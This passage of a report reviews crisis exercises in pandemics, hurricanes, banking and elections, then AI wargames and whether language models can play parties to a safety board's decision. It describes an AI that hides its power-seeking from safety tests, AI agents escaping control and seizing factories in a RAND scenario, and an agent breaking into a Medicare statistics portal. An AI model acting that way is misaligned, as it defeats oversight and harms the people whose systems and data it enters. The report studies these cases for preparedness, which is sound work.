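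Nuclear weapons may be an exception. Pauly studied the records of old American wargames in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that officials and military officers were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a hypothetical war with Iran to members of the American public, and a majority approved of a nuclear strike on a city to save American soldiers. The officials and officers may have been more cautious because of what they knew, or because they faced an opponent who could respond. A fair test would put them and members of the public through the same game.

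In a safety board's wargame, whether a player needs expertise probably depends on the role. An outsider can imagine being an employee whose savings are tied up in the company's shares, but would find it much harder to improvise a lender's response without knowing when a contract allows the lender to withhold a payment. A confident but uninformed guess could mislead the other players.

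## Have crisis exercises led to better decisions?

Military records rarely show what officials did after a wargame. Civil emergencies are better documented, because a public inquiry often follows a disaster, and its investigators can read both the exercise report and the emails that came after it. This evidence helps show whether an exercise failed because the organisers rehearsed the wrong scenario, because nobody fixed the weakness that participants had correctly identified, or because the fix did not help.

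Most of these exercises dealt with threats such as viruses and hurricanes, which don't react to a plan, so they provide little evidence about how to predict counter-moves. They provide better evidence on whether people change a plan after rehearsing it. Two simulations, of a British health reform and an American election, more closely resemble a safety board's problem because the players represented groups that wanted different things.

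### Rehearsing a pandemic

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the UK's governments, health services, local emergency partnerships and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. For three days they dealt with the seventh week of an imaginary flu pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise report concluded that the UK's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. One of its 22 detailed lessons was about the support care services would have to provide if hospitals discharged patients to free up beds.

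According to *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the Covid-19 inquiry, ministers met in February 2017, but nobody mentioned the main conclusion. They agreed to consider whether asking people without essential jobs to stay at home would slow the virus. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board started work the next month but left that question out of its plan. Its deadline slipped from early 2018 to 2019. Staff then moved to preparing for a no-deal exit from the European Union, and the board did not meet for a year. In June 2020, when Covid-19 was already widespread, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

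Some of the board's work was still useful, because its draft emergency bill gave the government a starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Some former ministers also told the inquiry that the Brexit planning had helped, because the government had hired 15,000 extra staff for it and could move some of them to the pandemic response.

Cygnus was also partly the wrong scenario. Because it began in week seven, the players had no chance to stop the virus early. Before 2020, no UK exercise had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. A board could make the same mistake in a wargame about dismissing a chief executive by starting play on the morning after the announcement. The players then couldn't find out whether a different announcement would have worked better.

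Eight months before Cygnus, officials had rehearsed an outbreak more like Covid-19. In Exercise Alice, an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases. The participants asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They listed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department did not assign any of the actions to anyone in particular, and it never finished the briefing paper or the quarantine planning. In September 2020 it conceded that a better understanding of Asian countries' methods might have led it to start building testing systems earlier. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, first heard of Alice in 2022, through the inquiry.

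The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of pandemic exercises, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019, according to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019). In the scenario, a flu that began in China was expected to make 110 million Americans ill. *Crimson Contagion*, an online summary of the draft report, says that the government lacked the money to respond to a severe pandemic and that participants were unsure which agency did what. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons.

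HHS's final *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case. Five months was too short to fix a shortage of money, so this failure is easier to excuse than the one after Cygnus. But deciding which agency was in charge would have cost far less, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) concluded that officials and experts had been warning about gaps in planning for decades.

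### A hurricane plan without buses

After a near miss in 1998, emergency planners in Louisiana wanted a plan for a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did not provide enough money to write one until 2004, and the planners then had just weeks to prepare. Planners usually write a plan and then test it in an exercise, but this time they held the exercise first and wrote the plan from the discussions.

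*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes a July 2004 exercise in which more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies worked through an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans, killed 67,000 people and left hospitals without power. Katrina struck in August 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000. The scenario greatly overestimated deaths but was right about the flooding, the stranded residents and the hospitals losing power.

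The participants also saw that rescued people would need buses. At a follow-up session in July 2005, they called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before a storm arrived. A New Orleans official told them that the city had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. The participants judged transport planning to be less than 10% done. When Katrina hit a month later, no level of government had arranged the buses.

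That session came ten months late because FEMA had postponed a meeting planned for September 2004 when it could not find $15,000 for travel. The Senate's investigators thought that Louisiana should have considered paying. The organisers had also cut pre-storm evacuation from the exercise, partly to save money and partly because other plans already covered it.

Parts of the unfinished plan did help. Rescue crews took thousands of people to high ground, and medical staff screened survivors at sites the participants had designed. State and local officials argued that such ideas had reduced the harm, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). But many of the people rescued then waited for days without food or water, because there was no transport to take them further.

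### Three years' notice of a bank run

In 2004 the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which then regulated banks, rehearsed what they would do if a major bank ran short of cash. According to the National Audit Office's *The Nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the exercise report noted that officials had given little thought to how they would deal with an insolvent bank whose collapse could spread, or who would be in charge, but the Treasury didn't treat this as a priority because the economy was doing well.

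In 2005 the three authorities concluded that the law would leave them only two options in a crisis, letting a bank fail or bailing it out. After two more exercises, in December 2006 and March 2007, they decided to develop a special procedure for failing banks. In May 2007 they agreed to write a consultation paper. The paper had still not appeared that September, when customers queued outside Northern Rock branches to withdraw their savings.

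The scenario closely resembled the real event. Calculated Risk's *U.K.: FSA Aware of Northern Rock Risks in 2004* (2009) quotes a Financial Times report that the 2004 exercise identified Northern Rock as the weak link and showed that its failure would damage HBOS, a larger lender. Regulators confirmed that both banks were central to the exercise. They said it was meant to uncover weak regulatory practices rather than predict which bank would fail, according to an extract in Dollars & Sense's *Failed Stress Tests...in 2004*.

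Edward Leigh, who chaired Parliament's public spending committee, said that "nothing much was done to remedy the weakness" (Bdaily, *Treasury were 'flat-footed' over Rock*, 2009). This is a little unfair, because officials did keep working on it, though without urgency. They were also rehearsing for other dangers, including a flu pandemic, for which about 70 financial firms prepared in a six-week exercise (Finextra, *UK's financial sector survives bird flu test*). None of this seems to have made the Bank of England doubt the arrangements. Its minutes for 12 September 2007, a day before the public learned of Northern Rock's rescue, record the executives' view that recent events had proven the strength of the arrangements (extract published by HuffPost UK).

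Parliament passed an emergency law in February 2008, and the government used it to nationalise Northern Rock. When another lender, Bradford & Bingley, collapsed that September, officials used the law to sell its deposits and branches over a weekend and take over the rest, at less risk to taxpayers. The authorities got an effective law within five months of a real bank run, after three years of exercises had failed to produce one.

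### A health market that crashed in rehearsal

In 1990, the British government was preparing to create an "internal market" in the National Health Service (NHS). Local health authorities would buy treatment from competing hospitals, and family doctors could volunteer to become "fundholders", with budgets for some of their patients' care. The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, campaigned against the reform. Its chairman, John Marks, asked the health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, for a formal pilot. Marks recalled Clarke replying that the doctors would sabotage it.

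The NHS in East Anglia ran a simulation called the Rubber Windmill. Its principal designer, Greg Parston, described it at a 2017 meeting of people involved in the reform, transcribed in *The NHS Internal Market* (MacKillop, Sheard and colleagues, 2018). Managers played their own real roles for three days, while the organisers pushed the market until it broke. Local councils lost money and could no longer look after patients who were ready to leave hospital, so hospitals could not deliver the treatment they had agreed to provide. The players also discovered that the health authorities had little idea how to buy care.

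The real market opened in April 1991 and didn't crash. *Back to the Future in NHS Reform*, a case study of day surgery in the north of England, found that the market had no significant impact on services. The American economist Alain Enthoven, whose ideas had influenced the reform, thought the government never let the market work. He complains in his paper *In pursuit of an improving National Health Service* that poor hospitals stayed open and that health authorities were not free to choose where to buy. The organisers had been looking for the point at which a strong market would break. Because the government introduced a weak one, we can't tell whether the simulated crash was a bad forecast.

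The finding about buyers held up better, but a simulation can identify a real weakness without anyone knowing how to fix it. Graham Winyard, a former senior official, said in 2017 that the NHS still could not buy care well, despite the programmes of work that followed the reform.

The witnesses disagreed about the simulation's influence. Parston believed it had strengthened the case for introducing the reform in stages, and Ken Jarrold, then a health service manager, said it had a huge impact on the service. Clarke said he had either never heard of it or forgotten it. Managers who wanted the market to work could use the findings, but Clarke was a minister in the middle of a public fight and had good reason to ignore a simulated crash.

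The doctors' response would have been harder to simulate. Health correspondents had guessed that perhaps 20 practices would volunteer to become fundholders. The economist Nick Bosanquet recalled that, within five years, fundholders covered about half the population. Marshall Marinker was one of only four council members at the Royal College of General Practitioners to oppose a motion rejecting the reform. A year later, he said, about half the council were fundholders.

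Someone playing "the doctors" would probably have kept up the association's public campaign and missed that individual doctors were quietly signing up. What AI researchers do could likewise differ from what their open letters say. Researchers sign a letter together and risk little by doing so, but each has to decide alone whether to resign.

East Anglia repeated the simulation every year. The Independent reported one later run in which patients who could afford private care abandoned the NHS. That did not happen on any large scale in the 1990s.

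### Gaming a contested election

The Transition Integrity Project, founded by the law professor Rosa Brooks and the historian Nils Gilman, ran four games in June 2020 about that year's US presidential election. More than 100 people took part, including former senior officials from both parties. Teams played the two campaigns, each party's elected officials and other groups. Each game started from a different election result: a clear win for Joe Biden, a narrow win for Biden, a win for Donald Trump, and an outcome too close to call. The project published its conclusions that August in *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition*.

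| What the games suggested | What happened |
|---|---|
| The count would last beyond election night, and Trump would use the delay to dispute it | News organisations named Biden the winner four days later, while Trump alleged fraud |
| Trump would contest a defeat into January, in court and by other means | He and his allies lost about 60 lawsuits, and he put pressure on state officials and the vice-president |
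| Some states might send rival sets of electors | Republicans in seven states signed rival certificates, but no governor or legislature endorsed them |
| Trump would try to use the Justice Department | He tried, but the attorney general said there was no fraud large enough to change the result |
| A clear Biden win would bring a fairly orderly transfer of power | A crowd attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021 |

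The last row depends on which game the real election resembled. Biden's lead of 4.5 percentage points nationally and 306 electoral votes to 232 looks like a clear win. But it could also be called narrow, because about 43,000 votes in three states separated him from a tie. The players had expected a crisis after a narrow win, so anyone scoring the games can count them as right or wrong about how orderly the transfer would be.

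The players expected street violence, but the published report did not predict that a crowd would break into the Capitol to stop the count. The games also seem to have understated resistance on Trump's own side. In January 2021 he considered appointing an acting attorney general who would support his fraud claims, but he backed down after senior Justice Department officials warned that they would resign together. A similar threat by OpenAI's staff also worked in 2023.

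In the game that Trump won, the Democratic strategist John Podesta, playing Biden, refused to concede. Publishing the results led Michael Anton, a former Trump official, to cite the games that September as a sign that Democrats were planning a coup. It is hard to trace any official decision to the games, partly because their organisers had no power to fix anything. Congress clarified the rules for counting electoral votes in December 2022, almost two years after the attack.

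### Which failure is most common?

Leaving out the election games, which had no official owner, the record points mainly to repairs that nobody made.

| Exercise | Weakness that participants found | State of the repair when the event came | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | No plan for quarantine or for expanding testing | No one responsible | Not repaired |
| Cygnus | Too little spare capacity in hospitals and social care | Most lessons incomplete | Not repaired, and the scenario left out the early stages |
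| Crimson Contagion | Unclear roles and too little money | Little action in five months | Not repaired |
| Hurricane Pam | No transport for rescued people | Buses not arranged, medical plans in draft | Not repaired, though other parts of the plan helped |
| UK bank exercises | No good way to deal with a failing bank | Consultation unpublished | Not repaired |
| Rubber Windmill | Health authorities did not know how to buy care | Programmes of work under way | Repair attempted, with little lasting effect |

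Five cases out of six is probably too high, because people remember these exercises, like the famous military games, for the disasters that followed. The same bias leaves out many exercises that rehearsed the wrong scenario. PBS (2006) found that only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises listed for 2004 were about hurricanes.

Systematic reviews could avoid this bias, but most of the studies they draw on don't measure whether exercises improve decisions. Hsu and colleagues (2004) looked for studies on training hospital staff to deal with mass casualties, and 21 of 243 publications met their criteria. Seventeen covered drills, four covered computer-based and similar training, and none covered tabletop exercises. The drills helped staff learn procedures and spot problems, but most of the studies had serious flaws. In a broader scoping review of health emergency exercises, Skryabina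 and colleagues (2017) found that much of the evidence concerned participants' knowledge and confidence. Neither review shows that organisations that rehearse handle real emergencies better than those that don't.

After-action reports are a poor substitute. The National Academies note that the United States has no standard way of conducting these reviews, and that worries about legal liability and politics discourage frank ones. A safety board has similar worries, since a document listing the ways its staff might defeat the board could end up in court.

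### What made people act on the findings

The board that followed up Cygnus had a job and a deadline, but these were not enough. It was short of staff, and the ministerial committee above it never met after February 2017, so no one was there to object when the deadline slipped. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him, so its main effect on him may have been to stop him asking questions.

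Small sums affected the timing of the Hurricane Pam exercise and the stage after it. The grant had to be spent by September 2004, which forced the organisers to hold the exercise that summer, and a missing $15,000 then delayed the next stage. Writing the plan during the exercise meant that FEMA had a draft to use when Katrina approached. FEMA's coordinator in Louisiana brought the contractor's planners into the command centres to remind people what they had agreed a year earlier.

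Repeating exercises has had mixed results. The UK's financial authorities chose a solution only after further exercises in 2006 and 2007. But officials running pandemic exercises kept finding many of the same weaknesses between 2003 and 2016 without fixing them. Repeating an exercise seems to help when the people who run it can change the plan and someone checks beforehand what has happened since the last one.

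Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. She also wanted governments to publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan within six months setting out who would do what. The UK Government (2025) was still reporting progress on both recommendations in June 2025, almost a year after she made them.

A safety board may find it easier to act than these governments did. Expanding a country's hospitals costs billions, while preparing evidence for the staff or calling a lender before an announcement takes a few days and needs nobody's permission. Other fixes, such as changing a company's charter or the terms of a loan, are the most likely to be unfinished when the board needs them, because they require the consent of people who may benefit from the weakness.

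## What have wargames about AI shown so far?

Researchers have run hundreds of exercises about advanced AI, and most of them begin after something has gone wrong. Players usually act as a government responding to a cyberattack, a pandemic or a rival's breakthrough. A safety board, by contrast, has to act before any disaster and then deal with how its staff, investors and business partners react. The exercises still provide some evidence about that situation, particularly a few in which players can oppose one another and three in Europe about a state-funded developer.

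### Games in which somebody can fight back

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, teams lead governments and AI companies through a period of rapid technical progress. Its facilitators have overseen 43 games in four years and report several recurring patterns. Races between the teams made the game's world less stable. Teams repeatedly negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was critical, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments.

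That last pattern matters most to a regulator, because a government may be wrong to assume that its national developers will go along with its plans. But these patterns come from the facilitators' experience of running the game, so they can't be used to estimate the odds that an agreement will hold. The games also share a basic design, much as Kesten Green's groups shared one description of each dispute. So if the rules reward racing, teams will race in game after game.

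The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how advanced AI might develop, runs exercises in which one player plays the AI. Others play governments, leading developers and people who work on AI safety. The AI player draws the AI's goals from a range that includes dangerous goals, harmless ones and mixtures of the two.

In one of these games, the US government was far more alarmed about AI, and more competent, than the real one is likely to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In another game, the organisers made China the alarmed and competent government instead. China regarded both an AI catastrophe and American dominance of AI as unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

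A player in both games attributed the difference to leverage. In the first, the United States was ahead and could have continued alone, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. China could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back a counterproposal. In the second, China wanted the pause but had less computing power and less influence abroad. It had nothing to offer an American government and a leading developer that were willing to take the risk. OpenAI's directors had a similar weakness in 2023, when they tried to restrain people who could leave for jobs elsewhere.

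### What two games can establish

Leverage is a plausible explanation for why the humans won the American version and lost the Chinese one, but two games are too few to show that it affected the results. If leverage had no effect and the humans had an even chance of winning each game, this result would still occur a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), and the two games would end differently half the time.

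Other things could also have changed the result. One of the organisers thought that China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier. If so, the loss may have been due more to one person's play than to China's position. The second game also started only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrived, which left China little time to catch up or bargain.

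Six games would be much more informative. Suppose three had a cautious American government and three a cautious Chinese one, and the humans won only the three American games. Luck alone would produce that split only 5% of the time, because there are 20 ways to choose three winning games out of six. Even then, the result would depend on the game's assumptions. For example, the AIs in these exercises are very persuasive, and the player who compared the two games was not sure that real AIs would be.

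A single game can still raise possibilities a board might not think of. In the Chinese version, a power struggle broke out inside an American developer, and it became important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request. A safety board could have full legal authority over a company without knowing which employees can change those instructions overnight. The American developers' safety tests also did not reveal how strongly the AI sought power, because they mainly checked for blatant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided.

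### A committee in Washington

RAND, an American research organisation, has published the most about its exercises, which it calls "Day After AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven, one of the researchers, wrote that the goal of the exercises was "not prediction but preparedness". In about a year, RAND ran nine crisis scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours. That total has since reached the hundreds, according to *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND's page about the team that runs the exercises.

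An exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. The players hear a briefing, discuss their options and recommend a response. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. At the end, the players review their initial advice.

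*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a wargame that began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people were dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in game time, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to seize factories.

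The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They would have struggled to prepare for a confrontation with China and ask for its help at the same time, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

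All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, and players in every group wanted the government to invest in faster ways to trace attacks. The organisers had designed the first turn around an unknown attacker, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The disagreements may be more informative. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither could agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be infected. Some players saw this as civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

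Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a great deal among the four groups. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, whereas nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between groups.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a wargame about a different crisis. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American developer announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

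The players' advice followed from what they already feared. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI work or slow down China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. An organiser could therefore get either recommendation by choosing whom to invite, and the chair of a safety board could do the same to support a decision already made.

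The players also had to judge whether the developer's claim was true. A company asking for public support has a reason to exaggerate, and a government that believes it without checking could end up protecting the company from its own safety board. Players wanted the government to build a framework for dealing with developers and enough expertise to check such claims. But they were all advising the president, so nobody was assigned to defend the company's claim or negotiate the terms of its support.

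RAND's largest published set of runs covers biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI was accidentally released and caused a pandemic, while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better surveillance for outbreaks, which would help against any dangerous virus and which AI developers have little reason to oppose.

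The format has spread beyond the United States. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by the Canadian think tank CIGI, comes from a full-day exercise that CIGI held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. Officials, academics and people from business took part.

By the definitions at the start of this report, RAND's exercises are tabletop exercises rather than wargames. In Robot Insurgency, all the players were on the same side, and RAND had written the second turn in advance. Players recognised that they would need companies' help to shut down robots and vehicles, but no player could refuse that help on a company's behalf. A player representing a company might have asked who would pay for the losses, or pointed out that its customers' hospitals used the same machines.

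Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario with changes, such as giving players a way to trace the attack quickly. With enough groups, this would be better evidence of the capability's value than a list of things players wished they had.

### Ministers and the developer they had funded

In the invented game about withholding a model, the ministry waited while the other parties fought. Three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France suggest one reason a real ministry might hesitate. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes them. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

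In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the state had publicly backed and funded, to carry out many cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers.

Officials found it hard to act against FlowGPT's developer because they would have had to admit that the government had failed to oversee it properly, and accept the political and economic damage from moving against a strategic asset. They also had no independent way to test the model, so they relied on the developer's risk assessment, which might be biased, and on whatever else it chose to tell them. Because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent time arguing over whether they were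 in one.

Some of this came from the scenario's writers, who decided that the state had funded the developer and introduced the rival model that took away the leverage ministers had in the first turn. But the reluctance came from the officials themselves, and the problem of dealing with a national champion dominated discussion in all three countries. Their reluctance is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a wargame about AI governance, because the players were the kind of people who would make such decisions.

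The finding about information is harder to interpret. Officials could tell from experience that their governments would struggle to evaluate a model, and their wish for independent experts deserves to be taken seriously. But because all the players were ministers, the exercises couldn't show how a developer would behave under pressure. A real developer might hand over all its information on the first day to keep its funding, or it might release just enough to make the criminals look like the only problem.

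State funding could also work in the government's favour. Officials suggested using public money and government contracts as leverage to get more information. The timing probably matters a great deal, because a ministry that makes disclosure a condition of a grant can insist on it in a crisis. If it asks for disclosure only after paying, it may have little to bargain with except the threat of withdrawing support from a company it has publicly championed.

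A safety board inside a state-backed developer faces the same reluctance. If the board withholds a model, it embarrasses the ministers who funded the company, and they may side with management even if their own experts share the board's concerns. None of the three exercises tested this, because the developer had no safety board, or at least none that the ministers dealt with. Adding one would be a simple variation.

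### A breach in Australia

Ten weeks after the European report appeared, the Australian government received an email about a real incident. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models usually have. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

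Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister later released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Its email to Services Australia arrived on 10 September, at an address set up for tip-offs from the public, and staff found it in a routine check the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent.

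By those dates, the news reached the prime minister's office 92 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI does not seem to have known what its agent had done. For at least 29, it knew but had not told Australia. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

European officials complained that a developer decides what to share. That fits the 29-day delay, but not the longer delay before it, when OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach. A law requiring prompt disclosure would not have shortened that earlier delay, though better monitoring of the agents might have. The complaint also doesn't explain the nine days afterwards, which came from how the email was passed along within the government.

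The politics were also different because OpenAI was a foreign company, so Australian ministers did not have to act against a developer they had built up themselves. As Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised both the delay and the choice of mailbox. He ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. This is consistent with the idea that public funding made the European officials reluctant, but a government that readily criticises a company may still find it hard to restrain.

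Even a closer match would be weak evidence that the exercises can predict events. Like the Desert Crossing seminar on Iraq, they raised so many worries that one was likely to come true. And since a government would probably depend on the developer's records in any serious AI incident, almost any incident would have seemed to confirm the finding. If the officials had estimated beforehand how many days a developer would take to report a breach, the Australian case could have shown whether they were too optimistic.

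The documents also suggest adding a person who plays the developer to future exercises. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. A written scenario can include a surprise announcement, but a person playing the developer would have to decide whether going public first was worth angering a government that was about to write AI safety legislation.

### What developers rehearse

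AI developers hold their own exercises, some of which concern attempts to restrain the developers. Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, October 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. They expect the catastrophe to be a cyberattack, most likely one that cuts people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

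OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and said it did not regard these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The planners assumed that Democrats would be gaining power after November's midterm elections and would move fast to shut AI down. They also expected this effort to run into trouble because many members of Congress know little about AI, the economy now depends heavily on building data centres, and people can already download capable models that no law could recall. The companies focus on educating members of Congress now because they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

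A developer might use any of these three obstacles as an argument against an order to withdraw a model, and a regulator can prepare answers now. The companies did nothing improper by preparing, and their preparation might even prevent a badly written law. But it leaves the two sides unevenly prepared, because the companies practised responding to officials while the European officials practised responding to an attack.

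Curi does not describe how the companies run these sessions, who plays the politicians, or whether anyone has changed a plan as a result. The report concerns pressure from outside the company, and does not mention executives rehearsing what they would do if their own safety board decided to stop them. Such a rehearsal would give them a conflict of interest, because they would be practising how to defeat the body that oversees them.

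### Who is missing from the room

The exercises differ most, for a safety board's purposes, in whether anyone can respond to what the players decide.

| Exercise | What the players decide | Who can respond during play |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | How to develop AI and whether to cooperate | Other governments and companies |
| AI Futures Project | Whether to pause, race or make a deal | Governments, developers, safety advocates and the AI |
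| RAND's Robot Insurgency | What to recommend to the US president | Nobody, since the next turn is already written |
| The European exercises | How ministers should handle the attacks and the developer | Nobody, since all the players are ministers |
| Developers' private exercises | How to handle a public and political revolt | Not public |

None of the exercises described here presents a board's decision to people playing that board's staff and investors. The power struggle in the AI Futures game came closest, but it was one event in a game about the whole world. An exercise meant to test a board's decision would need to spend most of its time on such a struggle, with separate players for the researchers, the chief executive and the company that supplies the computers.

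In RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used interviews, a review of research and observations from five exercises to work out how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks of AI. They suggest, for example, that investors and large customers could favour developers with better safety practices. That is a sensible role for investors, but a board also needs to know what those investors would do if better safety practices delayed a new model by three months.

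Smith and colleagues chose to focus on crises because, they argue, the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance, so policy is more likely to develop in response to particular incidents. This is a good reason for a government to rehearse incidents, but it applies less well to a safety board, whose job is to act before an incident happens.

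Once 26 people have died in Los Angeles, few would dispute that the government has to do something. When a board withholds a model because of worrying test results, it gives up real revenue to prevent a harm that is still hypothetical, so staff and investors have much more room to argue that the board is wrong. Exercises that begin with a disaster probably make restraint look easier than it would be for a board acting in time to prevent one.

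The exercises described here also have no published scores comparing what players expected with what later happened. This is reasonable for RAND's exercises, because their scenarios are not forecasts. Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 and early 2026, and no such attack occurred, which doesn't make the exercise a failure. But without an attack, nobody can check whether officials would have behaved as the players did.

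Board decisions would be easier to check, because they happen more often than catastrophes. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and its safety committee had already delayed releases twice. If a group had wargamed the shelving in August and written down how it expected staff, SoftBank and Microsoft to react, anyone could by the end of October have compared those predictions with what happened. That would be only one case, but a dozen would start to show whether Green's results hold for AI developers.

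## Can language models play the other parties?

The AI exercises held so far left out a safety board's own staff and investors, the people who matter most to it. A board could already use a language model to play them. Present evidence suggests that the model would help directors find moves they had missed, but would be a poor guide to how likely any of those moves is.

*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the complaint that wargames with human players are expensive and hard for outsiders to inspect. A model can play the researchers, the lender and a rival company hundreds of times, leaving a full record. Very few people need to be involved, so the plan is also less likely to leak. An AI developer's board would have to choose its model carefully, though, because the managers it was planning around might be able to read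 the company's own logs.

Hundreds of runs are worth less than they seem. Suppose each run is either right or wrong about what the real parties will do, and call the correlation between any two runs' errors ρ. Then *n* runs carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. If ρ is 0.2, 300 runs are worth 300 / 60.8, or about five, and adding thousands more would never get the board past five. The 0.2 is only an illustration, but ρ is unlikely to be zero when every run uses the same brief and the same model.

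### How to build one

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, an open-source program for running written wargames. A language model, people or both can handle each stage of a game, from preparing the scenario to analysing the result. One of its demonstrations was a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident.

In the game about the invented committee that wants to withhold a model, the organiser would write a role prompt for each party. The cloud company's prompt would list its aims in order of priority, the concessions it will not make, and the payment due in six weeks. On each turn, the program would send each party its prompt and the public record so far, then collect its move.

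The umpire can be a person, a model or a fixed rule. At George Mason University's National Security Institute, a human umpire checked the AI player's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them. Sandro Andric's negotiation experiments used a rule that counted a game as a compromise only if at least two parties kept making concessions near the end. Kenneth Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) describes his nuclear crisis games, in which players announced what they intended, could then do something else, and could remember being deceived. This design would suit a game with a chief executive who promises to cooperate while rallying the staff.

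### A notebook decides whether anyone settles

In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents bargain over a regulation for up to 15 turns. One agent played the authority that would decide any issue left open at the end, and the others played banks, trade groups and similar parties. On its turn, each agent read its private brief and the last five turns, then chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counter-offer or leave.

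The parties failed to reach agreement in 314 of 315 games. Andric then had each agent keep short private notes on who had conceded what and which issues were still open. With that one change, two of the model families reached agreement in 84 of 90 games. Giving the agents the same notes already written made no difference, so they had to write the notes themselves.

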